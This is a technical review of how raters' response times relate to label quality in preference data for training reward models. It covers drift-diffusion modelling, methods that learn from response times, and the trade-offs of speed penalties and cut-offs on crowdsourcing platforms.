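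The median time per dialogue fell from 5.49 minutes in the first round to 4.69 in the last. Agreement between raters hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327. The psychologists and communication experts in the group also wrote fuller answers, listing an average of 3.27 possible consequences of the persuasion per dialogue, up from 2.28.

People may have sped up partly because they remembered the dialogues, but they also became faster over the two weeks in which every dialogue was new. Their average score on a workload questionnaire rose from 50.8 to 60.6, so they didn't find the work easier.

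Markiewicz and colleagues then used the labels to teach language models the same task. With 30 examples from the last round, one model's answers had an average overlap of 0.536 with the labels from the middle two weeks, where 1 is a perfect match. With examples from the first round, the overlap was 0.521. The team treats the higher overlap as a sign of better labels. It could also mean that raters had settled into habits by the middle of the project and kept them, right or wrong.

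The team discarded all times below one minute as likely skipped texts, so the results apply only to people who became quicker at doing the work, not to people who label without reading.

### Speed and agreement in the Setswana study

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students as they labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. The students trained on 65 tweets, then labelled seven batches of 500. The team measured speed as the time between a rater's consecutive labels, which, unlike response time, includes any pauses between tweets.

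The median gap fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch, while kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that guessers choose every label equally often, so with five possible labels, the fall in kappa corresponds to a drop in raw agreement from about 94% to 68%.

The rise in speed and the fall in agreement happened at different times, so the first and last figures alone are not good evidence that working faster reduced agreement. Agreement was stable between the first and second batches, when speed increased most. It fell most between the fourth and fifth, from 0.82 to 0.64, after speed had levelled off. Speed also made no visible difference on individual tweets, where the gaps were almost the same whether all three students agreed, two agreed or none did.

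Students who found early on that they could work quickly may still have grown careless later, and seven batches are too few to rule this out. The tweets were also short. Reading 15 words takes about four seconds, so a nine-second gap leaves time to read a tweet and think about it. The study is good evidence that moderately quick work on short texts can be as consistent as slower work, but weak evidence about labels given too quickly for the rater to have read the text.

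#### Long runs of the same label

The team also looked for "autopilot" behaviour, in which a rater gives the same label many times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students, who also produced more runs of at least five from the fifth batch onwards, as agreement fell.

This is consistent with a loss of attention, but the mix of tweets also affects run length. If the dataset's final positive, negative and neutral labels were shuffled at random, the average run of identical labels would be about 1.6 tweets long. A batch with more negative tweets would produce longer runs even from a careful rater. Run length is easy to monitor, but a developer should compare it with the length expected by chance from the batch's mix of labels.

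#### Labelling at the same time

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and a similar sense of where to draw the line between labels. They also point to the university calendar, as the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines. The students spread the seventh batch over a month, and an average of more than 20 days separated a tweet's first and last labels, compared with less than one day in the first two batches.

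Students who reached the same tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking, even though the labelling tool hid their answers from one another. That could explain a kappa as high as 0.98 in a task where raters often disagreed over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Short intervals were also more common in the early batches, when agreement was high anyway. The study didn't assign students to work together or apart, so it can't show that working at the same time caused the higher agreement.

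It also doesn't show which labels were correct, because the tweets had no independent answer key and three students who discussed their answers could have agreed on the wrong ones. The later labels may also have been less consistent without being less accurate on average.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly tests whether a rater's fast labels are worse than the same rater's slow labels on equally difficult items, which a developer would want to know before giving single labels less weight for being fast. The Setswana study and the one by Markiewicz and colleagues follow the same people over time, but speed changed along with practice, fatigue and the material. The *Phrase Detectives* results compare different people on the same item.

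Gold items could provide the evidence if the developer also recorded response times. The developer would group the items by difficulty and length, then compare each rater's accuracy on faster and slower answers within each group. If fast answers were right 80% of the time and slow ones 90%, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 200 of each. Few raters see that many gold items, so the developer would have to combine these comparisons across many raters. The result would show whether hurrying usually lowers accuracy, but not whether it does for any particular rater.

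## When is a fast answer a sign of a clear preference?

A rater may answer quickly because one response is plainly better, and in that case a speed penalty would reduce the weight of a good label. Psychologists and economists who study simple choices usually treat a short response time as a sign of a strong preference. Several research teams have used this idea to build training methods in which a quick label makes the model learn a larger difference between two responses. Most of these methods start from the drift-diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people decide.

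### How the drift-diffusion model works

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a build-up of evidence. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978, and researchers have since used it for choices such as which of two foods to eat. The person first takes in the two options, and the time this takes is called non-decision time. The evidence then starts at zero, rises when something favours the first option and falls when something favours the second. Its average rate of change, the drift *v*, reflects how much more the person values the first option, and random noise also pushes it up and down. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches a boundary at +*a*, and the second if it reaches −*a*.

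The boundary *a* measures caution. Someone with a high boundary waits for more evidence, which takes longer but leads to fewer mistakes. If the first option is better, so that *v* is positive, and the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, then

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a reward gap of 2*av*. The second formula follows from the first. Noise averages out, so the average evidence at the end of a decision is *v* times the average decision time. The evidence always ends at +*a* or −*a*, so its average is also *a* times the difference between the two choice probabilities, or *a* tanh(*av*). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *v* gives the mean time.

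The table shows a careful rater on a hard and an easy comparison, and a hasty rater on a comparison of medium difficulty.

| Case | *a* | *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater, hard choice | 1.5 | 0.2 | 65% | 2.18 | 1.77 |
| Careful rater, easy choice | 1.5 | 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hasty rater | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.19 |

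The easy choice and the hasty one are both much quicker than the hard choice, but the careful rater is almost never wrong and the hasty rater is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The hasty rater is faster on average, but individual times vary so much that a cut-off between 0.23 and 0.75 would not reliably separate the two. A cut-off would not work at all for a less extreme rater, with *a* = 0.87. On the hard comparison this rater takes 0.75 on average, exactly as long as the careful rater on the easy one, and chooses the better option only 59% of the time.

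The model also implies that, if a rater's boundary stays the same, their fast answers to a given comparison are exactly as accurate as their slow ones, because response times have the same distribution for right and wrong answers. Fast labels are worse only if the boundary moves, for instance because the rater is tired and settles for less evidence. A system that penalises speed is therefore using response time as an indirect measure of a low boundary.

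Accuracy on gold items can help identify hasty raters, provided the items aren't too easy. With *v* = 5, even the hasty rater is right 99% of the time. With *v* = 1, the careful rater is right 95% of the time and the hasty one 73%. A developer who picks the gold items with the most certain answers may therefore miss raters who do read but stop too soon.

### What times add to choices

Someone who strongly prefers one option picks it nearly every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how strong the preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The shop can't tell from the skips alone whether a customer mildly dislikes a product or would never buy it, but customers may be quicker to skip the products they would never buy.

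The effect shows up clearly in the formulas. These are the results for a careful rater (*a* = 1.5) at four strengths of preference.

| *v* | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4% | 2.23 |
| 0.2 | 64.6% | 2.18 |
| 2 | 99.75% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.50 |

Telling *v* = 2 from *v* = 3 with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 1,900 choices but only about 20 decision times, because the choices differ only in how often very rare mistakes occur. For weak preferences, choices are more informative than decision times. Telling *v* = 0.1 from *v* = 0.2 takes about 500 choices or about 15,000 decision times.

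The bandit study combines the two kinds of evidence. A bandit is a system that learns by repeatedly choosing what to try next, and here it chooses which pair of options to show a person in order to find their favourite before a time limit. If *c* is +1 when the person picks the first option and −1 when they pick the second, the formulas above give

$$\frac{\text{average of } c}{\text{average decision time}} = \frac{v}{a}$$

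People who choose consistently and quickly get a high ratio. The team assumed that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, so the system could estimate the weights by ordinary linear regression on these ratios.

To test the method, the researchers took three datasets of real choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated that participant's answers to new questions. The system that used response times picked the wrong favourite less often than the one that used only choices. The choice-only system still did worse when it asked about close pairs, where choices are most informative, partly because people take longer over them.

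These simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the results show that the method works if the model is right, but not how well it would work with real people whose attention wanders. The researchers warn that wandering attention may make response times unreliable in crowdsourcing.

The ratio also depends on the boundary. It measures *v*/*a*, so a low boundary can look like a strong preference. The ratio is 2/1.5, or about 1.33, for the careful rater on the easy comparison, and 1/0.5, or 2, for the hasty rater. The hasty rater therefore appears to have the stronger preference, although their *v* is half as large. The ratio still ranks one person's preferences correctly if their *a* stays constant, because every *v* is divided by the same number. But using it to weight different raters gives more weight to those who wait for less evidence.

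### Learning a reward model from one label per pair

The bandit method averages several answers to the same question, but most preference datasets have only one or a few labels per comparison. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) adapted the idea to reward models trained on such data.

With *a* set to 1, the difference in reward between the two responses, *r*, equals the average of the choice *Y* (+1 or −1) divided by the average of the decision time *T*. A developer could train one model to predict the average time *t* for each comparison and then fit *r* by making *rt* as close as possible to *Y*. But any error in the predicted time causes an error in the estimate of *r*. If the predicted time is 10% too long, the estimate is about 9% too small.

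Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the actual time and a rough first estimate of the reward, *r̃*, which can come from ordinary training on the choices. The loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2\Big]$$

If the predicted time is too long, *T* − *t* is negative on average, and the middle term corrects most of the shortfall. If the predicted time and the first estimate of the reward are both 10% too high, the final estimate is less than 1% too high, because the remaining error depends on the product of the two errors. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal.

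The advantage is greatest when rewards differ a lot. For reward models that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the variance of the usual estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the variance of their estimate grows only linearly.

In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, the corrected loss roughly halved the mean squared error of the learned rewards when raters were very cautious (*a* = 2.5), from 20.2 to 10.1. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, fell by only 18%. Much of the improvement was therefore in judging how much better one option was, and less in judging which was better. This could still help a language model trained on the rewards, since reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

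The team also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images that people have compared. They used the real images but simulated the choices and response times. An existing reward model scored the images in each pair, and the researchers used the drift-diffusion model to generate a choice and a time from the difference in scores. The corrected loss again gave better rewards than training on choices alone.

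At least one experiment has used real people's response times throughout. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, asked 30 people to choose between mobile phone contracts while an eye tracker recorded what they looked at. They assumed that people decide faster when two contracts differ more in value, and their model included a separate baseline for personal speed. Adding response times and the time spent looking at each feature brought the model closer to people's actual preferences than using comparisons alone. But these were volunteers in a laboratory comparing a few features of a contract, so the result may not carry over to paid raters reading two long answers.

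### Mixed groups and a shared boundary

Response times may also help when raters want different things. Suppose half of a group strongly prefers response A (*v* = 3) and half mildly prefers B (*v* = −1), all with a boundary of 1. The average preference is 1, in favour of A, but only 56% of the group chooses A. A group in which everyone was almost indifferent, with *v* = 0.12, would split the same way. However, the first group would decide faster, with a mean decision time of 0.55 compared with 1.00 for the second.

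*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) presents a method that uses response times to recover a group's average preference without knowing which rater gave which label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses them for a related problem, adapting a reward model to a new type of person from a few examples of their choices. It proves that choices alone aren't always enough for this, and shows that adding response times overcomes that limitation.

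Both methods assume that all raters have the same boundary, which rules out a group in which some people are careful and others hasty. The first can estimate that boundary from the data, and the second sets it at one half. In the example, a group of almost indifferent raters with a boundary of 0.74 would also choose A 56% of the time and have an average response time of 0.55. Someone who assumed a boundary of 1 would conclude that these raters had strong, conflicting preferences, when they had weak ones and decided too soon.

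### Ranking times within groups

*ResponseRank* relies only on the weaker assumption that, within a suitable group such as one rater's labels, faster answers usually reflect stronger preferences. It doesn't use the drift-diffusion formulas or the length of a response time in seconds.

For each comparison, the method takes the reward gap *s* between the response the rater chose and the one they rejected. It ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom. The reward model then learns gaps that make this ranking likely under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. For two comparisons, with gaps *s*<sub>1</sub> for the faster and *s*<sub>2</sub> for the slower, the probability of the ranking is

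$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

If the reward model gives the faster comparison a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the ranking has a probability of 0.49. Swapping the gaps lowers the probability to 0.22, so training pushes the model towards a larger gap for the faster comparison. The zero at the bottom of the ranking keeps the gaps positive, so the model also learns which response the rater preferred. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so labels without a recorded time can go into the same training run.

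The researchers first tried this on simulated data, with 50 comparisons for training and 200 for testing. They split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied the response times in each group by a random number, to imitate raters who work at different speeds. The method needed 61% to 83% of the training data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The table shows accuracy on the test comparisons when both methods used all the training data.

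| How the simulation produced choices and times | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time depends exactly on preference strength | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Choices and times include random noise | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Ranking times across groups did worse than ignoring them, which supports comparing each rater's times only with that rater's other times. The gain was smallest, at 1.4 percentage points, in the drift-diffusion simulation, where the times were noisiest. These simulated raters differed in speed but not in caution, and fast groups were as accurate as slow ones, so the test doesn't show what would happen if some raters were fast because they were careless.

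### Real times in MultiPref

The ResponseRank team then tested the method on real comparisons of language-model responses from MultiPref, one of the few preference datasets that record how long each rater spent on a comparison. To imitate ordinary data collection, they randomly drew one of the four labels for each comparison. They used these labels to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, ranking times within groups of labels from the same rater on texts of similar length. For comparison, they also ran the method with other signs of preference strength and with random rankings. The scores are averages over 30 runs on RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models.

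| Sign of preference strength | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random ranking | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Rater's own statement (slight or clear preference) | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Ranking comparisons by response time did no better than ranking them at random, and both made the reward model worse than using no ranking. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, response-time and random rankings again gave almost the same accuracy, 72.4% and 72.2%. Ranking by agreement among raters did help, so the method can work with a good measure of preference strength. But measuring agreement requires several labels for each comparison, whereas a website can record response times at almost no cost.

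The correlations in the data help to explain the failure. For a typical rater, the correlation between response time and agreement among raters was only −0.08, although faster answers should go with greater agreement. The correlation between response time and text length was +0.47. Agreement is an imperfect measure of how strongly one person feels, so response time could be somewhat more closely related to strength of preference than the −0.08 suggests.

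MultiPref may also be a hard test for response times because the recorded time covers more than the overall choice. It includes the time raters spent making the separate judgements described earlier, stating the strength of their preference and justifying their choices. A rater with a clear preference might even take longer because they had more to write. The researchers suggest that times could work better in a simpler task with one quick choice per comparison.

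They also ranked response times across all raters together, and on new MultiPref comparisons this did worse than random rankings. One explanation they offer is that some raters are always fast and give poor labels, which are then treated as strong preferences, although they didn't check the quality of those raters' labels directly. The same confusion between haste and certainty arises in the drift-diffusion model.

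### When reading takes most of the time

The drift-diffusion model suits tasks in which people take in both options almost at once. In the visual comparison task mentioned earlier, the easiest choices were only 0.8 seconds quicker on average than the hardest, about the time it takes to read three words. The two responses to the necklace question take about 98 seconds to read, so a rater who reads them 5% more slowly than other text of the same length takes about five seconds longer. People may take longer to decide between texts than between images, but variation in reading time could still hide most of the difference between an easy choice and a hard one.

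In the model, reading is part of non-decision time, which most studies treat as the same for every item. Using total response time instead of decision time made little difference in the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, but each simulated person had a fixed non-decision time. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks. Their corrected loss tolerates small errors in the assumed non-decision time, but differences in reading time can be many times longer than the decision.

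Subtracting an estimated reading time wouldn't solve the problem completely, because people often start deciding while they read. They get evidence at an uneven rate, depending on where the important passages are. A careful rater may reject a response within seconds if it opens with an obvious falsehood, but may need several minutes to reach an equally clear preference if the only false step in a proof is in its last line. A rater who stops halfway through that proof will be faster, and may well prefer the wrong response.

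More detailed records could separate some of these cases. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a study in which people questioned language models about a topic and judged the answers, either one at a time or side by side. About ten times a second, the system recorded where each person's gaze and mouse pointer were, down to the character of text. A developer could use data like these to check whether a rater who answered after ten seconds had found a decisive error in the first paragraph or had never looked at the second response.

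## How can a system penalise speed, and whom does the penalty hit?

Response times alone don't show whether a rater guessed or saw an obvious answer. A speed penalty therefore relies on how likely a fast answer is to be a guess, and it will reduce the weight given to some careful raters. More complex designs are meant to reduce these mistakes by accounting for the text, the rater's usual pace or the accuracy of the labels, but they need more data.

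### One fixed cut-off

The simplest rule treats any label made in less than a set time as suspect. Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, applies such rules to sets of tasks. One of its examples bans anyone who completes a set of ten simple classification tasks in under 10 seconds. Toloka suggests setting the cut-off for cheating at the time it takes to complete the tasks with random answers, or at half that time to catch only bots.

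Few careful people work as fast as someone clicking at random, so this cut-off wrongly flags few raters. However, it misses anyone who guesses a little more slowly, and it doesn't adjust for the task. Ten seconds may be plenty for comparing two one-line greetings, but raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a difficult question.

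### A minimum reading time

A developer can set a minimum response time that accounts for length by dividing the number of words by the fastest plausible reading speed. At 600 words a minute, the minimum for the two responses about necklaces is 41 seconds. A minimum of 98 seconds, based on an average reading speed, would be too strict because it would penalise about half of the people who read every word.

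Even a generous speed limit can penalise fast readers. A limit of 500 words a minute would require raters to spend about 120 seconds on each pair of stories in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* and would penalise more than half of the professional reader's work.

The minimum time should be based only on words that the rater hasn't already read. An average comparison has 356 words, including an 84-word prompt, so the minimum at 600 words a minute is 36 seconds. It should drop to 27 seconds if the rater has just judged another pair with the same prompt, and to about 14 seconds if they have also read one of the responses. Items that the developer repeats to measure consistency need a similar allowance.

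Careful raters may also skip text. The 356-word average comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 people judged comparisons from Anthropic-HH. The text was blurred except where a rater pointed the mouse, so the team could estimate which words each person read. Raters skipped more words in the response they rejected than in the one they chose (22 against 16 on average), mostly near the end.

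Skimming had no clear connection with disagreement. Raters who agreed with each other looked at 58% of the words, and those who disagreed looked at 57%. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315, so a speed penalty would have hit the raters who agreed slightly harder. But raters who all skip the end of a response can agree and still miss an error there. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking questions about the later parts of the text, which tests reading more directly than a timer does.

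### Comparing raters with themselves

A third design compares each time with the same rater's usual pace. Response times have a long tail of slow answers, so it works better with their logarithms:

$$z = \frac{\ln T - m}{s}$$

A system can measure how fast a label is by the rater's own standards with *z* = (ln *T* − *m*)/*s*, where *T* is the response time, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rater's log times on texts of similar length. For a rater who typically takes 60 seconds, with *s* = 0.5, a label given after 22 seconds has a *z* of about −2. The system could penalise labels with a *z* below −2 or reduce a label's weight gradually as *z* falls.

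The logarithm matters because a limit based on untransformed times can be impossible to reach. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows researchers to reject a submission for speed only if its time is at least three standard deviations below the study's average. If a study takes ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of four minutes, that limit is minus two minutes.

Comparing each response time with the rater's own usual time avoids penalising people who always read fast, but it also misses people who always guess. A rater who typically clicks after five seconds would have to answer in under two to reach a *z* of −2. If log times follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of a careful rater's labels also fall below that point through ordinary variation. A developer could reduce a label's weight only when it is fast both for the rater and for the text, but would still need an absolute minimum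 time or a gold test to catch habitual guessers.

### Separating guesses from considered answers

If some labels are guesses, a graph of response times may show two humps, one for quick guesses and one for considered answers. A mixture model estimates the size and shape of both groups, then calculates the probability that a label belongs to the faster one:

$$P(\text{guess} \mid T) = \frac{\pi\, g(T)}{\pi\, g(T) + (1-\pi)\, h(T)}$$

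Here π is the overall share of guesses, *g* is the distribution of response times for guesses, and *h* is the distribution for considered answers. Suppose 5% of labels are guesses with a typical time of 5 seconds, considered answers typically take 60 seconds, and the log times in both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5. A label that took 10 seconds has a 93% chance of being a guess, compared with 18% at 15 seconds and 1% at 20 seconds. The system can weight each label by the probability that it is a considered answer.

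The two humps could instead come from short and long texts, or from easy and hard comparisons. If the faster group consists of guesses, its labels on gold items should be right about half the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the fast responses probably came from easy items.

### BCCTime: modelling time and accuracy together

BCCTime, a method Venanzi and colleagues built for the ZenCrowd data, combines response times with the labels. It extends Bayesian Classifier Combination (BCC), which estimates the true answers and each rater's confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true answer.

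BCCTime also assumes that each rater has a propensity, ψ, which is the probability of making a genuine attempt at an item. This resembles the commitment level η, except that a genuine attempt can still be wrong. It further assumes that genuine attempts at each item fall between a shortest and a longest plausible time for that item. The model treats labels outside those limits as spam unrelated to the true answer, so it penalises very slow answers as well as very fast ones. It estimates the limits, propensities, confusion matrices and true answers together, since each depends on the others.

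The team tested BCCTime on the American and Indian ZenCrowd labels and on 6,000 sentiment labels for 300 tweets about the weather. The ZenCrowd scores are the probability that a method ranks a relevant link above an irrelevant one, so random answers score 0.5. The tweet scores are the share of each category's tweets that the method identified, averaged across categories.

| Method | ZenCrowd, United States | ZenCrowd, India | Weather tweets |
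|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.382 | 0.386 | 0.727 |
| One accuracy figure per rater | 0.720 | 0.626 | not applicable |
| BCC | 0.642 | 0.541 | 0.705 |
| BCC with propensity, without time | 0.774 | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| BCCTime | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.730 |

The last two rows show that response times added 0.075 for the Indian raters but only 0.006 for the American ones. BCCTime estimated that 93% of the American raters made genuine attempts more than half the time, compared with 60% of the Indian raters. Times may therefore help most when many raters are careless, though two groups are too few to establish this. On the tweets, adding times improved the BCC methods, but even then they barely beat a majority vote.

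The ZenCrowd results may also exaggerate the benefit, because majority voting did worse there than random answers. With labels that misleading, many ways of discounting bad raters would help. The longest plausible time for American raters was also estimated at around 10 seconds, which is puzzling because the same team had found better labels among those that took more than 80 seconds.

Preference data would be harder for BCCTime, partly because many preference comparisons have only one label. The ZenCrowd items had five or six each on average, and the tweets had 20. When the team reduced the number of ZenCrowd labels, the simpler method with one accuracy figure per rater did better than BCCTime, because BCCTime has more quantities to estimate. BCCTime also assumes that every item has a true answer, so it could rate someone with unusual tastes as inaccurate.

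### Most penalised labels may be careful ones

A speed cut-off that catches most careless labels can still penalise a larger number of careful ones, because careful labels are more common. Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are careless, and 60% of these are fast enough to be penalised, compared with 8% of careful labels. The system penalises 300 careless labels and 760 careful ones, so only 28% of the penalised labels are careless.

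A stricter cut-off for what counts as fast wrongly flags fewer careful labels but also catches fewer careless ones. If the log response times of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags only 1% of careful labels catches about 25% of careless ones.

| | First cut-off | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labels penalised (of 500) | 300 | 125 |
| Careful labels penalised (of 9,500) | 760 | 95 |
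| Share of penalised labels that are careless | 28% | 57% |
| Careless share of the other labels | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The result also depends on how common careless labels are. If 20% of labels were careless, 65% of the labels penalised under the first cut-off would be careless.

Deleting the fast labels can make a dataset less informative. If careless labels are random, the measured preference for one response over another is proportional to η, the share of labels that are careful, while random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, *n*. For close comparisons, η√*n* is therefore a rough measure of how informative the labels are. It is 95.0 before any labels are deleted. Deleting all the fast labels lowers it to 92.4 under the first cut-off and leaves it almost unchanged under the stricter one, at 95.1.

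Reducing the weight works slightly better. Under the first cut-off, a fast label has a 72% chance of coming from a careful rater, compared with 98% for the others, so its best relative weight is 0.72/0.98, or about 0.73. Using that weight raises the measure only to 95.3. The benefit could be larger if careless raters share a habit, such as choosing the longer response, because their errors then don't cancel out.

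Real surveys show a similar trade-off. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* examined 62,639 responses from six samples. It classed respondents as bogus if they lived abroad, gave several irrelevant answers, took the survey repeatedly or approved of everything. Its main speed cut-off was three minutes, compared with a median time of seven minutes.

| Cut-off | All respondents flagged | Bogus respondents flagged |
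|---|---|---|
| Under 3 minutes | 1.5% | 13% |
| Under 4 minutes | 5.6% | 25% |

If the samples were of similar size, about 4% of all respondents were bogus. In that case, roughly a third of those flagged at three minutes were bogus, but fewer than a fifth of those flagged at four. Some of the other flagged respondents may have been careless in ways the definition didn't cover.

In the sample from a crowdsourcing website, bogus respondents were slower than everyone else, with a median time of 701 seconds compared with 489. Pew Research Center cites another study suggesting that such people may struggle with English or do several jobs at once, and a penalty for speed would miss both groups.

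### What the penalty removes from the training data

Among careful labels, a speed penalty falls more heavily on those for easy comparisons. Suppose half of the comparisons in the example are easy, and 14% of careful labels on easy pairs are fast, compared with 2% on hard ones. Of the 760 careful labels penalised under the first cut-off, 665 would be on easy pairs. Deleting all 760 would reduce the easy pairs' share of the careful labels only from 50% to 47%. But the lost labels would include many strong preferences, such as quick rejections of a response that encourages violence, so a reward model would have less evidence that such responses deserve a much lower score.

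Some of this loss matters little, because an easy pair produces only a small correction once the reward model has learned the right order. The loss matters more for rare kinds of content, where the model may have few other examples.

Practised raters also lose weight if the system doesn't update its estimate of their normal pace. If a rater becomes 25% faster with no loss of accuracy, like the workers whom Hata and colleagues followed, the share of their labels below the old limit of *z* = −2 rises from 2.3% to 7.7% with *s* = 0.5. Speed can change within ten questions. In *Autocompletion interfaces make crowd workers slower, but their use promotes response diversity* (Liu and Bagrow, 2018), people named the category that a word belongs to. Without autocompletion, the median delay between the last keystroke and submission fell from 7.0 seconds on the first question to 4.2 on the tenth.

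Updating the norm solves this problem, but a rater who gradually becomes careless also resets the norm. Accuracy on gold items can help distinguish practice from declining effort.

### When the recorded time is wrong

All of these designs assume that the timer measures work on one comparison. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers sometimes open several tasks in separate browser tabs and complete them later, so Liu and Bagrow ignored the time at which a worker accepted a task. If someone opens ten comparisons at once and spends 20 seconds on each, the recorded times run from 20 to 200 seconds, and nine of the ten would pass a 30-second minimum.

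Submitting answers in batches can have the opposite effect. A careful rater may read ten comparisons on one page and then enter all ten answers in 15 seconds. A system that measures the time between answers would record about 1.5 seconds for each. Timing the whole page avoids that mistake but can hide a single guess among nine careful answers.

Breaks distort a rater's average as well as individual times. If a rater spends 60 seconds on each of ten comparisons but takes a 20-minute break during one of them, the average rises to three minutes. The other nine labels then look three times too fast, although the median is still 60 seconds. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* dropped times far from the median to limit the effect of breaks. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of preferences between pieces of music, excluded eight of 8,054 listening times for exceeding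 500 seconds, probably because someone had left the page idle.

Better timers would remove some of these errors. Liu and Bagrow planned to record when the browser window was active. For preference labels, the clock could also start only when both responses have loaded, and pause when the rater switches to another window. Such a clock would still count staring at the screen as reading, and raters who know the cut-off can wait before answering.

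### Checking a label instead of reducing its weight

Lowering a label's weight costs nothing, but the developer never learns whether the label was wrong. A second rater can check it. In the example with 1,060 fast labels, about 150 of the 300 careless ones would be wrong even if every comparison had a clear answer, because guesses are right half the time. The developer would therefore pay for about seven reviews for each careless mistake found. Since most fast labels were careful, it makes sense to keep the first label and add the second to it.

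Review is most useful where a mistake would have serious consequences or where several signs of carelessness appear together. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* describes rules that send rejected work back to be redone. This provides an independent check only if a different rater redoes the work.

Some projects can accept fast, imperfect labels and combine several. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) showed people a stream of images for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key when they saw, for example, a dog. The team told people that it expected mistakes, and it corrected for their delayed reactions. Combining five people's responses gave 97% precision, the same as a majority vote of three people who worked at their own pace. The fast method took 0.5 seconds of work per image instead of 5.1, though it could miss more of the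 target images. People cannot compare two long answers in a tenth of a second, but the experiment shows that combined labels can be precise even when individual raters make errors.

Checking raters with gold items takes less work than reviewing every fast label. After a run of unusually fast answers, the system could give the rater more gold items and reduce the rater's weight only if accuracy is poor. *Beyond Labels* (2026) also checked accuracy first, using gold items to exclude inattentive participants before modelling how long people took to answer.

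### Penalising one label or the whole rater

One fast label is weak evidence of carelessness, but several are stronger evidence. An example rule from Toloka blocks a rater if at least four of ten responses took less than three seconds. The table shows how often a four-in-ten rule would catch different raters if fast labels were as common as in the first example and occurred independently.

| Rater | Share of labels that are fast | Chance of at least four in ten |
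|---|---|---|
| Fully careful | 8% | 0.6% |
| Careless half the time | 34% | 46% |
| Always careless | 60% | 95% |
| Fully careful but a fast reader | 30% | 35% |

The rule protects the typical careful rater well, but it doesn't protect raters who are consistently quick because they read fast. Collecting more labels would only strengthen the system's mistaken judgement of them.

The rule also becomes harsh if it counts fast labels over an unlimited period. Toloka counts all of a person's submissions in a pool of tasks unless the developer sets a limit. One of its examples rejects all of a rater's work after four fast submissions. If a fully careful rater gives 50 labels, each with an 8% chance of being fast, the chance of at least four fast ones is about 57%, so this rule could discard dozens of careful labels.

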